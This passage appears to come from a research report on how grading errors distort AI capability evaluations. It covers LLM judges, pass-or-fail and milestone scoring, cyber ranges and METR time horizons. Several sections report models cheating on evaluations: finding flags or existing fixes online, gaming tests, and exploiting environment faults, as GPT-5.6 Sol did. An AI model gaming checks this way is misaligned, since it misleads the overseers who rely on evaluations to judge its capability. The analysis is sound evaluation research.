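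| Original item | Met? | Reworded item | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boils away a measured volume of the water | No | Measures something that depends on the amount of salt in the water | Yes |
| Weighs the dry salt that remains | No | Converts the measurement into grams by a valid method, such as weighing the dry salt or comparing with water of known saltiness | Yes |
| Gives the result in grams per litre | Yes | Gives the result in grams per litre | Yes |

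The answer fails the original rubric, meeting one of its three items, but passes the reworded rubric. The reworded items state what each step has to achieve and mention particular methods only as examples.

Rewording the rubric can lead the judge to accept wrong answers. Suppose another answer proposes to pour the water through a coffee filter and weigh what stays behind. That answer fails automatically under the original rubric. Under the reworded one, rejecting it depends on the judge's own knowledge that dissolved salt passes through a filter, and Krumdick and colleagues found judges weakest when grading depended on their own knowledge. Listing the filter as an example of an invalid method would reduce that risk.

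The evaluator could instead change the question to ask explicitly for the boiling method. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend revising the question and guidance together, so that if the guidance requires two items out of five, the question asks for two. UK AISI usually has people or AI systems answer the draft questions in two or three rounds. If the answers are hard to grade, it takes that as a sign that the guidance needs work. Naming the method would make it fair to mark the weighing answer wrong, but the test would then measure a narrower skill.

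### Instructions to be strict

The wording of the general instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two university computer-science exams. In the first, 570 students wrote programs for computer-vision tasks worth 35 marks. Two people independently marked every student's work, and their average mark served as the standard. The judges received the question, the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's code. On average, the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61 marks, while the best judge differed from their average mark by 1.64.

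The researchers then changed the opening lines of the prompt. The normal version described the judge as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The harsh version called the judge harsh, told it to give the lowest defensible score to any work that was incomplete or faulty or that departed from the rubric, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With this change, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had an average error of more than 8 marks out of 35. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. In further tests on three models, the word "harsh" by itself changed the average error by less than two marks. The sentence about partial credit was enough to make two of the three stop awarding any marks. One of those two also awarded no marks when the prompt called it fair instead of harsh but kept the other two sentences.

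The judge model's final score sometimes left out marks that its written reasoning had awarded. On one 12-mark question, it gave 437 students zero, although its reasoning had awarded partial credit in 86 of those cases. In one of the 86, both human markers had given full marks, and the judge's reasoning listed 10 marks' worth of completed work.

The leading commercial models held up much better, but they also became stricter. To see this, one needs the column in the results headed "bias". The average error ignores whether a mark was too high or too low. Bias is the average of the judge's mark minus the human mark, so a negative value means that the judge gave too little. Together the two figures show how many marks the judge wrongly withheld per student:

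marks withheld = (average error − bias) / 2

| Exam | Judge | Instructions | Average error | Bias | Marks withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (35 marks) | Claude Opus 5 | Normal | 3.54 | −3.24 | 3.4 |
| First (35 marks) | Claude Opus 5 | Harsh | 5.17 | −5.02 | 5.1 |
| First (35 marks) | GPT-5.5 | Normal | 2.43 | −1.65 | 2.0 |
| First (35 marks) | GPT-5.5 | Harsh | 4.43 | −4.25 | 4.3 |
| Second (about 65 marks) | GPT-5.5 | Normal | 3.54 | +1.23 | 1.2 |
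| Second (about 65 marks) | GPT-5.5 | Harsh | 3.70 | −1.38 | 2.5 |

On the second exam, the harsh instructions barely changed GPT-5.5's average error but more than doubled the marks it withheld. The average error alone would not show this effect. GPT-5.5 gave marks rather than pass-or-fail verdicts, so these results don't translate directly into false negative rates.

Rubrics and reference solutions can have a similar effect without harsh wording. One open-weight judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave students 7.35 marks too few on the first exam even with the normal instructions. In its explanations, it often penalised valid differences from the reference solution, such as other variable names or a different order of layers in a neural network. Removing the reference solution cut its average error by about three marks on the first exam but made almost no difference on the second.

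Some evaluators tell the judge to fail an answer when in doubt. Several of Feng and colleagues' early graders could reply that they were unable to judge, and between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this reply were correct. Failing those answers would have turned most of them into false negatives. The reply was hardly a sign of a wrong answer, since in one part of the same data, 82% of all the answers that people could assess were correct.

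### Evidence that the judge never sees

An AI agent's attempt at a hacking task can run to hundreds of commands. If the agent gains access halfway through but finishes with a message about a later problem, a judge given only the ending may well record a failure. The same can happen if the evaluation software cuts the transcript to fit the judge's input limit.

The exam study is a smaller-scale example of judges grading with missing evidence. The researchers removed all program output, including printed results and plots, from the students' files and did not run the code. The judges therefore had to apply the rule about work that "does not run correctly" without seeing whether the code ran. Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this led to grading errors on valid but unconventional code.

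A judge's reasoning can also use up its output limit before it gives a score. This happened in 705 of the 709 permanently failed gradings for which logs survived. The researchers excluded the affected students from the results. An evaluation that counts a missing score as a failure would produce a false negative whenever the attempt had succeeded. The study's prompts were roughly 16,000 to 22,000 characters long, which is short compared with many agent transcripts, so it provides little evidence about how the judge's sensitivity changes as transcripts get longer.

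### Judges that are too generous

LLM judges can also be too generous. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* lists a preference for longer outputs and for text from the judge's own model family among the known problems. On the second computer-science exam, 15 of the 17 open-weight models gave too many marks under the normal instructions. The harsh instructions made seven of the 17 more accurate on that exam because they offset some of the generosity.

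Removing the reference solution can make a strict LLM judge lenient. On the first exam, Gemini Flash-Lite gave 1.78 marks too few with the reference solution and 3.30 too many without it. An evaluator who removes a narrow reference to avoid false negatives may get false positives instead.

Fluent prose doesn't always get high marks from an LLM judge, however. Yeadon and colleagues also had their models mark 275 physics essays, and without examples the models gave lower marks than the human markers did. Sample essays with known marks brought the models' average close to the human one, but their ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to the human ranking. UK AISI, which gives its judges detailed guidance, found no evidence that they favoured their own answers.

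### Agreement with experts on dangerous-capability tasks

The research organisation RAND published an early test of LLM judging in dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and weapons. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 11 language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and used an automated grader to score the instructions against rubrics. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader did as well as human experts.

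The highest-scoring models in that study were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the finding is based on answers from systems that are now several generations old. A stronger system may give correct instructions that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Persaud and colleagues call for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. They also name the sequence of steps as an unsolved problem in rubric design, which matters because a laboratory procedure can sometimes work in more than one order.

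UK AISI checks its judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that suits ordered grades such as incorrect, partially correct and correct. Its finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90. When a system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from a new family, experts usually grade 50 of its answers to each question set to check that the judge still agrees with them. This check gives limited evidence about false negatives when scores are low. If only 10 of the 50 answers are correct and the judge recognises all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of correct answers overall (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

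In cybersecurity, *SecRespond* (2026) tests whether AI agents can investigate and repair a computer system after a break-in. Three LLM judges from different developers score each step, and the benchmark uses their average. A security expert independently graded 10 attempts at each of 60 steps. Agreement between the expert and the judges was 0.94 (weighted kappa), and the judges were slightly stricter. *SecRespond* presents this strictness as reassuring because strict judges are less likely to overstate what an agent can do. However, they can also understate it, which is the more dangerous error when the results are used to argue that an AI system is incapable.

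An LLM judge can also agree with human experts and still reject correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a benchmark of biological discovery, an LLM judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace three human experts. But the judge and the experts were all assessing whether answers matched the reference, so they could all reject a correct discovery that differed from it.

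*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state whether they validated an automatic grader and, for full credit, to give a measure of its agreement with human experts. A single measure of agreement can miss that a grader's errors are heavily one-sided. The published counts for the legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* give a respectable kappa of 0.74, but that judge rejected 12 correct answers for every wrong one it accepted. It typically erred by failing answers that were factually consistent with the reference but less specific. A rank correlation can miss even more, because a judge that took the same number of marks off every answer would still have a correlation of 1.

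## Partial success under pass-or-fail scoring

If a system completes most of a long task, such as an attack on a company network, and then gets stuck, a pass-or-fail grader records the attempt as a failure. That verdict may be right for one claim about the system and a false negative for another, even if the grader applied its rule correctly.

### One attempt and two claims

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave results for The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network used as a test. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full network takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end.

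Suppose that one of its runs completed exactly 16 steps. A developer could cite the failing verdict in support of either of these claims:

- **The system cannot finish the attack alone.** Only a full takeover counts as a success. The run stopped halfway, so the verdict is correct.
- **The system gives an attacker no meaningful help.** Any run that leaves an attacker much better off counts as a success. Sixteen completed steps might do that, because the attacker could take over from a position that would otherwise have cost hours of work. If so, the verdict is a false negative.

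Whether the run helps depends on the attacker. A professional might have managed those steps without the system, while the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template probably couldn't have. AISI's automated runs involve no human attacker, so they can't show whether the system would help one. In its later work, AISI still did not measure how much the models could help a person, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which adds that a person steering the agent might improve its results.

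The two claims differ most in laboratory work. A chat model cannot do physical work, so it would score zero on any test that required it to finish a laboratory procedure alone. Yet in December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at lab work they previously could not have done.

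Sometimes a failed run is only weak evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, after getting stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the run had not properly tested that skill. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

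### Finish-only scores and step counts

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The April results look quite different depending on the score:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Average steps in the attempts that did not finish | 16 | about 18 |

The finish-only score gives Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that can't get past the first step. Anyone who followed only that score would have seen no progress until April, then a sudden jump to 30%. The step count shows that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

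The average step count can also mislead. Mythos Preview's average of 22 combines complete takeovers with attempts that stopped a little past the middle, and these would mean very different things to a defender. The last row of the table follows from the other two. Three finished attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven. When Mythos Preview failed, it got hardly further on average than Opus 4.6 did.

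Other models soon finished the range as well. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's May figures showed 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

Later in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The two explanations would support different arguments that the model is incapable. A human partner, for instance, could supply the planning but might not be able to supply the skill.

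A step count also needs a list of steps. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Without a planted route, evaluators have no ready-made list against which to measure how far GPT-5.6 Sol got. (The Astra models' passes need a caveat of their own, because a misconfigured router gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.)

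### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Milestone scoring gives credit for each completed stage of a task, and the result depends a lot on how evaluators add up the credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports several partial scores alongside the rate of complete success, which is too coarse for such hard tasks. One partial score is the share of checkpoints at which every step is correct, and another is the average share of correct steps per checkpoint. If a task has four checkpoints of five steps each, and an agent gets one step wrong at every checkpoint, it scores 0% on completed checkpoints and 80% on correct steps.

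Milestones can also help evaluators estimate a success rate that is too low to observe directly. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in 2024. If a system finishes a task once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need 10,000 full attempts on average to see a single success. But if the task consists of four stages and the system passes each one 10% of the time, a few dozen attempts at each stage would show it. The evaluators start the system at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiply:

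P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage n, given stage n − 1)

This assumes that the system must pass through these stages in this order. A system that finds another way to the goal gets no credit for it, much as a rigid success rule fails a valid solution that its author didn't foresee.

The method also works only if the separate tests capture any connection between the stages. Suppose a system finds a good approach to a two-stage task one time in ten, passes both stages when it does, and fails both when it doesn't. It finishes the task 10% of the time. If each stage is tested separately from a fresh start, the system passes each one 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 1%.

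Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested how well such estimates work in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They took ten multi-step tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, and had GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo attempt each whole task 100 times and each of its milestones 100 times. When a full attempt counted as a success only if the system gave the correct value at every milestone in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. It fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks when attempts were graded on the final answer alone, and the estimates were consistently too low.

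Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps follow a strict order, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger errors on tasks such as debugging a big program, where an engineer can reasonably start in several places. A cyber attack seems more like debugging than like a chain of logic questions, so a low milestone estimate is only weak evidence that a model is incapable. The study covered ten tasks and two models that are now old, so it can't establish how large the error would be today, but the cause of the error doesn't depend on the models' age.

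They also tested a method that Phuong and colleagues designed for systems that get stuck. A human expert looks through the system's possible next actions, ordered from most to least likely, and picks the first useful one. If that action is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the system's top choice is right, the factor is only 1/2, so a system whose top choice was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. The estimates were always too low and bore little relation to the true success rates.

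### A record with no successes

One of Phuong and colleagues' tests had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone, for a total of 40 failures per model. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts a model with such a record could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task would stay below 1%.

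The calculation starts from the highest success rate that fits the record. If a system passed each stage 8.8% of the time, 40 failures in a row would happen about once in 40 tries, which is the 2.5% chance of error that the confidence level allows. The rest depends on what the system loses when it fails. (An "attempt" here is one try at one stage.)

- If every failure sends the system back to the beginning, it needs four passes in a row. The chance of that is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, and the record covers up to 185 attempts.
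- If the system keeps the stages it has passed, it needs four passes in total, in any pattern. The record then covers only 10 attempts.

An attacker who steals a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so many real attacks are probably closer to the second case. Both figures assume that there is no other route to the goal, that the successes have no shared cause, and that the grader was right all 40 times. The calculation is valid only if every attempt failed, so a single false negative would invalidate it.

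### Repeated attempts and expected cost

An attacker who can keep trying may not mind a low success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators also report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a system succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, the expected cost is $500 per success. This is an average. An attacker who spends $500 has a 64% chance of at least one success and would need to spend about $1,490 to raise that chance to 95%.

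In one of Irregular's own hacking challenges, on misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved. It would be true to say that the model "usually fails" them, but someone with $1,000 could cover the average cost of a success in either one.

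With so few successes, one grading error has a large effect. In the example with 100 attempts, if the grader counted two successes but missed a third, the true cost per success is $333 rather than $500.

When a system never succeeds, the formula divides by zero, so Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping. AISI's figures show why this is useful. A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so its ten failed attempts cost up to about $850. Ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), at which each success would cost about $330. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost an estimated $1.19, so ten failures cost about $12. DeepSeek V4-Pro also completed fewer steps and may well be incapable of the attack, but $12 of failed attempts is not much evidence for that.

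Allowing more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in a single attempt can also raise the success rate. Models were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) defines all its metrics in terms of how an agent's score changes with the money, tokens or time it uses.

Expected cost is a useful measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is much less relevant to a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders and close off the route. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes between succeeding at least once in k attempts and succeeding in all k. A system that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three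 attempts and a less than 3% chance of succeeding in all three. Prices fall over time, so Irregular recommends repeating the tests or reporting token counts along with dollar costs.

### When the unfinished step is the hard one

Partial credit can overstate the danger because steps differ in difficulty, so completing 16 of 32 steps may not be half the work. A system that completes every routine step but cannot complete the one that requires real skill will have a high step count and still be unable to carry out the attack. If a system passes three of four stages 90% of the time and never passes the fourth, its average pass rate is 67.5%, but the product of the four rates is zero, which is the right answer if there is no other route. Irregular likewise treats a task that a model cannot solve as a real limit, whatever the attempts cost.

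The claim that a system gives attackers no meaningful help can also hold when the system completes many steps. If the attacker could easily have done those steps alone, and needed help with the one the system missed, the system has saved some time but not made a new attack possible. Steps were also easier to complete in AISI's early ranges, which had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. On a live network, an alert at the third step might have ended the attack.

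This objection works only if the evaluators know which step is hard, and for whom. A step that stops a model may be routine for a person. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, an attacker with ordinary IT skills might have gotten it through. Evaluators can check this by starting the system just past the step where it stalled. If it then completes the rest, the argument that the system is incapable depends on that one step, and the developer has to show that the attacker in the risk model couldn't complete that step. The obstacle may also be temporary. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and AISI reported the first complete takeover of the same network two months later.

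## Whether grading errors lower or raise measured capability

A grader that misses some real successes, which lowers the score, usually also passes some real failures, which raises it. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, six misses and three false passes turned a true success rate of 25% into a score of 22%. With the same six misses and ten false passes, the score would have been 29%. Grading errors therefore understate capability only when misses outnumber false passes, which depends on the true success rate as well as on the grader.

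### The break-even rate

A pass can come about in two ways. The system can really succeed, which it does in a share θ of attempts, and the grader recognises the success with probability s. Or the system can really fail, which it does in a share 1 − θ, and the grader passes the attempt anyway with probability 1 − c. Adding the two gives the expected pass rate:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It credits the resulting correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, whose formula uses the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

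Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error in the score:

p − θ = (1 − c)(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is the share of all attempts that are false positives, and the second is the share that are false negatives. The score is too low when the second term is larger, which happens when

θ > (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + (1 − s))

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. If s is 0.8 and c is 0.98, the grader misses one success in five and passes one failure in fifty, and the break-even rate is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%.

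| True success rate (θ) | Passes from real successes | Passes from real failures | Observed pass rate (p) | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% | +0.9 |
| 9.1% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 40% | 32.0% | 1.2% | 33.2% | −6.8 |

This grader is ten times as likely to misgrade a success as a failure, but it still overstates the capability of the weakest system. At a true success rate of 5%, there are 19 failures for every success, so the grader is expected to produce more false positives than false negatives.

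Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same break-even rate and illustrate it with a hypothetical, more lenient judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The break-even rate for this judge is 75%, and a system that never gave a right answer would score 30%.

An evaluator who knows the break-even rate can tell the direction of the error from the observed rate p, without knowing the true rate θ. As long as the grader is more likely to pass a success than a failure, p always lies between θ and the break-even rate. If the break-even rate is 9%, a system that scores 33% must have a true rate above 33%, and a system that scores 6% must have a true rate below 6%.

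Arguments that a system is incapable usually rest on low scores, which false positives affect most. The claim that grading errors hide capability is therefore weakest where it would matter most, unless c is very close to 1.

### Secret strings and lenient judges

When c is exactly 1, the break-even rate is zero and every grading error lowers the score. Capture-the-flag tasks come close to this, because a system that hasn't solved the challenge has almost no chance of producing the flag, a long random string. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a language-model tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and human reviewers confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts. CAISI reports that none of the guesses was right.

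However, flags can leak. CAISI found that some models looked up published answers to the challenges online, and that in one case the flag had accidentally been left in a configuration file the models could read. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models passed by cheating in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, models passed by looking up the existing fix in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. These figures are all lower bounds because the tool used to search the transcripts can miss cases.

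The share was much higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a system can exploit known software flaws. That test's grader looks for an effect on the target server, and several models produced the effect without using the intended flaw. Because the effect can have several causes, it is weaker evidence than a random string, which indicates that the system reached the place where the evaluators hid it.

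These are shares of all attempts, so they are directly comparable to the share of attempts that a grader wrongly fails. If CAISI's counts are complete, grading errors on net lower measured capability on Cybench when the grader wrongly fails more than 0.3% of attempts. On the internal CVE-Bench, the threshold is 4.8%.

Models try to cheat far more often than they pass by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat on flag-based cyber tasks. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheat has affected its reported scores. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. θ is zero on such a task, so the only error a grader can make is to pass a cheat.

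A review that looks only for undeserved passes raises specificity but leaves sensitivity unchanged, so the remaining errors all lower the score. Such a review takes little work when the score is low. If a system passes two attempts in 100, a reviewer can rule out false positives by reading two transcripts, while any false negatives are among the other 98. If the system passes nothing, there are no false positives, so any grading error must be a missed success.

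This shows the direction of the error but not its size. An exact-match checker should rarely reject a correct flag. Most remaining misses will be unusual cases, such as a system that finds the flag but runs out of budget before submitting it. A score of zero on a flag-based suite may well be accurate about whether the system found any flags.

An LLM judge has to decide whether a plausible answer is right, with no secret to check for, so its specificity depends on its knowledge and on any reference it is given. In the trivia study by Feng and colleagues, the break-even rate is 12% with the strict judge's error rates and 47% with the more forgiving grader's. Switching to the forgiving grader removed most of the false negatives, but also most of the reason to expect low scores to understate capability.

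### Why harder tasks may hide more successes

The break-even rate falls when sensitivity falls. With c still at 0.98, reducing s from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the break-even rate from 9% to about 4%. Sensitivity probably drops as tasks get harder and systems get stronger, but this is mostly an inference from how evaluators build graders, and nobody seems to have measured it directly.

Long tasks leave more room for solutions that the checker's author didn't foresee. Suppose a checker covers 98% of the valid choices a system might make at each decision in a task. If the task has twenty independent decisions, the checker accepts only 67% of valid solutions (0.98²⁰). This calculation applies only to checkers that depend on how the system did the task, such as software tests that expect a particular function name or rubrics that list particular methods. It doesn't apply to checkers that look for a flag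 at the end of the task, because the flag is the same whichever route the system took.

Evaluators also have fewer solutions for debugging the grader when a task is hard. An easy task comes with many correct attempts by earlier models and by people, and each of them can expose a rule that is too strict. A task that nobody has solved may come with only its author's solution, which the grader was probably written to accept. A main author on METR's time-horizon work writes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and that most of the longer tasks in METR's suite have no human baseline (a timed attempt by a skilled person). A successful baseline would also have tested the grader independently. On CORE-Bench, for example, many grading faults surfaced only once an agent was good enough to run into them.

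Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of the unsolved tasks than of the whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and the graders for 50 of them reject every correct solution. A system that can solve 90% of the sound tasks passes 855 and fails 145, of which 50 are faulty. If the evaluators then drop the solved tasks and keep the 145 as a harder test, a later system that can solve all of them will score only 66%. Sensitivity is 95% on the full benchmark but 66% on the smaller set, even though no grader has changed.

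The CyberGym audit provides some measured support for this. Ding and Wu found that 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the set, had inconsistent materials. In some, the description and the patch concerned a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report, and in others the patched program still contained a flaw that fitted the description. GLM-5.3 failed 221 tasks, of which 104 (47%) had inconsistent materials. The inconsistent tasks may also have been harder for other reasons, since the audit did not control for difficulty. A misleading description can also cause a real failure, so the 104 are not all false negatives. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, which found faults in more than half of the tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve, fits the same explanation.

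Other changes have the opposite effect. Stronger systems may be better at finding undeserved passes, which would lower specificity. In CAISI's Cybench transcripts, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models in the analysis, got flags by finding answers online. But AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Harder tasks also lower the true success rate. If sensitivity has dropped to 0.5, so that the grader misses half of the successes, and specificity (c) is 0.98, a system with a true success rate of 3% will score 3.4%, which is slightly too high.

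### Code that passes the tests but fails review

METR's work on software is the best-known evidence that automatic grading overstates what AI systems can do. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. METR scored the attempts automatically with tests the human developers had written, and the model passed 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points).

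METR reviewers then read a sample of 15 attempts, one per task, and judged whether the project could merge the code without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the code as having "often passed all test cases but very rarely passed manual review".

This looks like a grader whose every pass was a false positive, but the reviewers also recorded what was wrong with each attempt:

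| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function correct | 3 | 0 |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Ready to merge | 0 | 0 |

If success means code that works, the tests produced one false positive and no false negatives, and the score on this sample was 27% when the true rate was 20%. None of the four passing attempts was ready to merge, so by that stricter standard all four were false positives and the true rate was zero. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the stricter standard. The three working attempts had shortcomings such as inadequate tests or documentation, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing attempts. Someone who wanted a working attack tool would care little about missing documentation.

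The sample is also too small to show that false negatives are rare. Although none were found among 11 failures, the true share of failures that are missed successes could still be as high as 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified with four maintainers of the projects concerned. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, without knowing which fixes came from an AI system. The share they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR had already adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had merged. Their objections ranged from poor style to fixes that didn't solve the problem, so here too only part of the gap is the kind of grading error that matters for an inability argument.

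To look for false negatives, reviewers in this study read 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one task (3.7%, with an upper limit of 16%). This is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's estimate that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro wrongly failed 24% of attempts. However, OpenAI had screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, and METR's merge standard counts fewer failed attempts as valid than a standard that requires only a working fix.

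A score can also be misleading when the grader makes no mistakes. As METR's note explains, developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate how well models do in the real world. A better grader wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

### Inputs that hit the wrong flaw

CyberGym shows how one set of grading errors can be biased in either direction. The patched program may fix several flaws, so an input that crashes only the unpatched program can pass by triggering the wrong flaw. In a task from HarfBuzz, a text-rendering library, the intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input crashed a different part of the program and passed because the patched version also fixed that bug.

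The model passed 85.3% of the tasks. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the 1,286 passing inputs had hit a flaw other than the intended one, and 10 more gave too little evidence to tell. When they also required the input to hit the intended flaw, the pass rate fell to 78.8%. This stricter score leaves out the 20 inputs that hit the intended flaw but failed because they crashed both versions. Counting them, the true success rate is 80.1%.

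The net direction reverses if any flaw that a sanitizer confirms counts as a success. These figures follow from the audit's counts, with the few cases of insufficient evidence treated as real failures:

| What counts as a success | True rate (θ) | Sensitivity (s) | Specificity (c) | Break-even rate | Error in the 85.3% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input triggers the intended flaw | 80.1% | 98% | 67% | 95% | 5.2 points too high |
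| The input triggers any confirmed flaw | 94.2% | 90% | 89% | 53% | 8.9 points too low |

The rule is lenient when the claim is that the system cannot reproduce a particular flaw, and it would overstate the ability of any system that succeeds less than 95% of the time. But the same run understates what the system did if the claim is that it cannot find ways to crash software.

Even under the narrow definition, some of the 89 undeserved passes are doubtful evidence of weakness. In 28 of them, the task's description and patch both pointed to a different flaw than the crash report did, so a system could have followed the description as the evaluators asked and still found the "wrong" flaw. The verdicts are also unvalidated and cover only one run of one model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the change of direction.

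### Three time horizons for one model

A passing grade that a system got by cheating is a false positive, and if there are enough of them the score can become uninterpretable. METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It got three very different results:

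| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. The largest is clearly inflated, because it credits the model with tasks it didn't solve legitimately. The smallest may be too low to support a claim that the model is incapable, because it counts attempts that end in cheating as failures. Such an attempt is a real failure at the task, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

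Treating these attempts as missing avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It can also introduce bias. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, dropping those attempts removes mainly real failures and makes the model look more capable.

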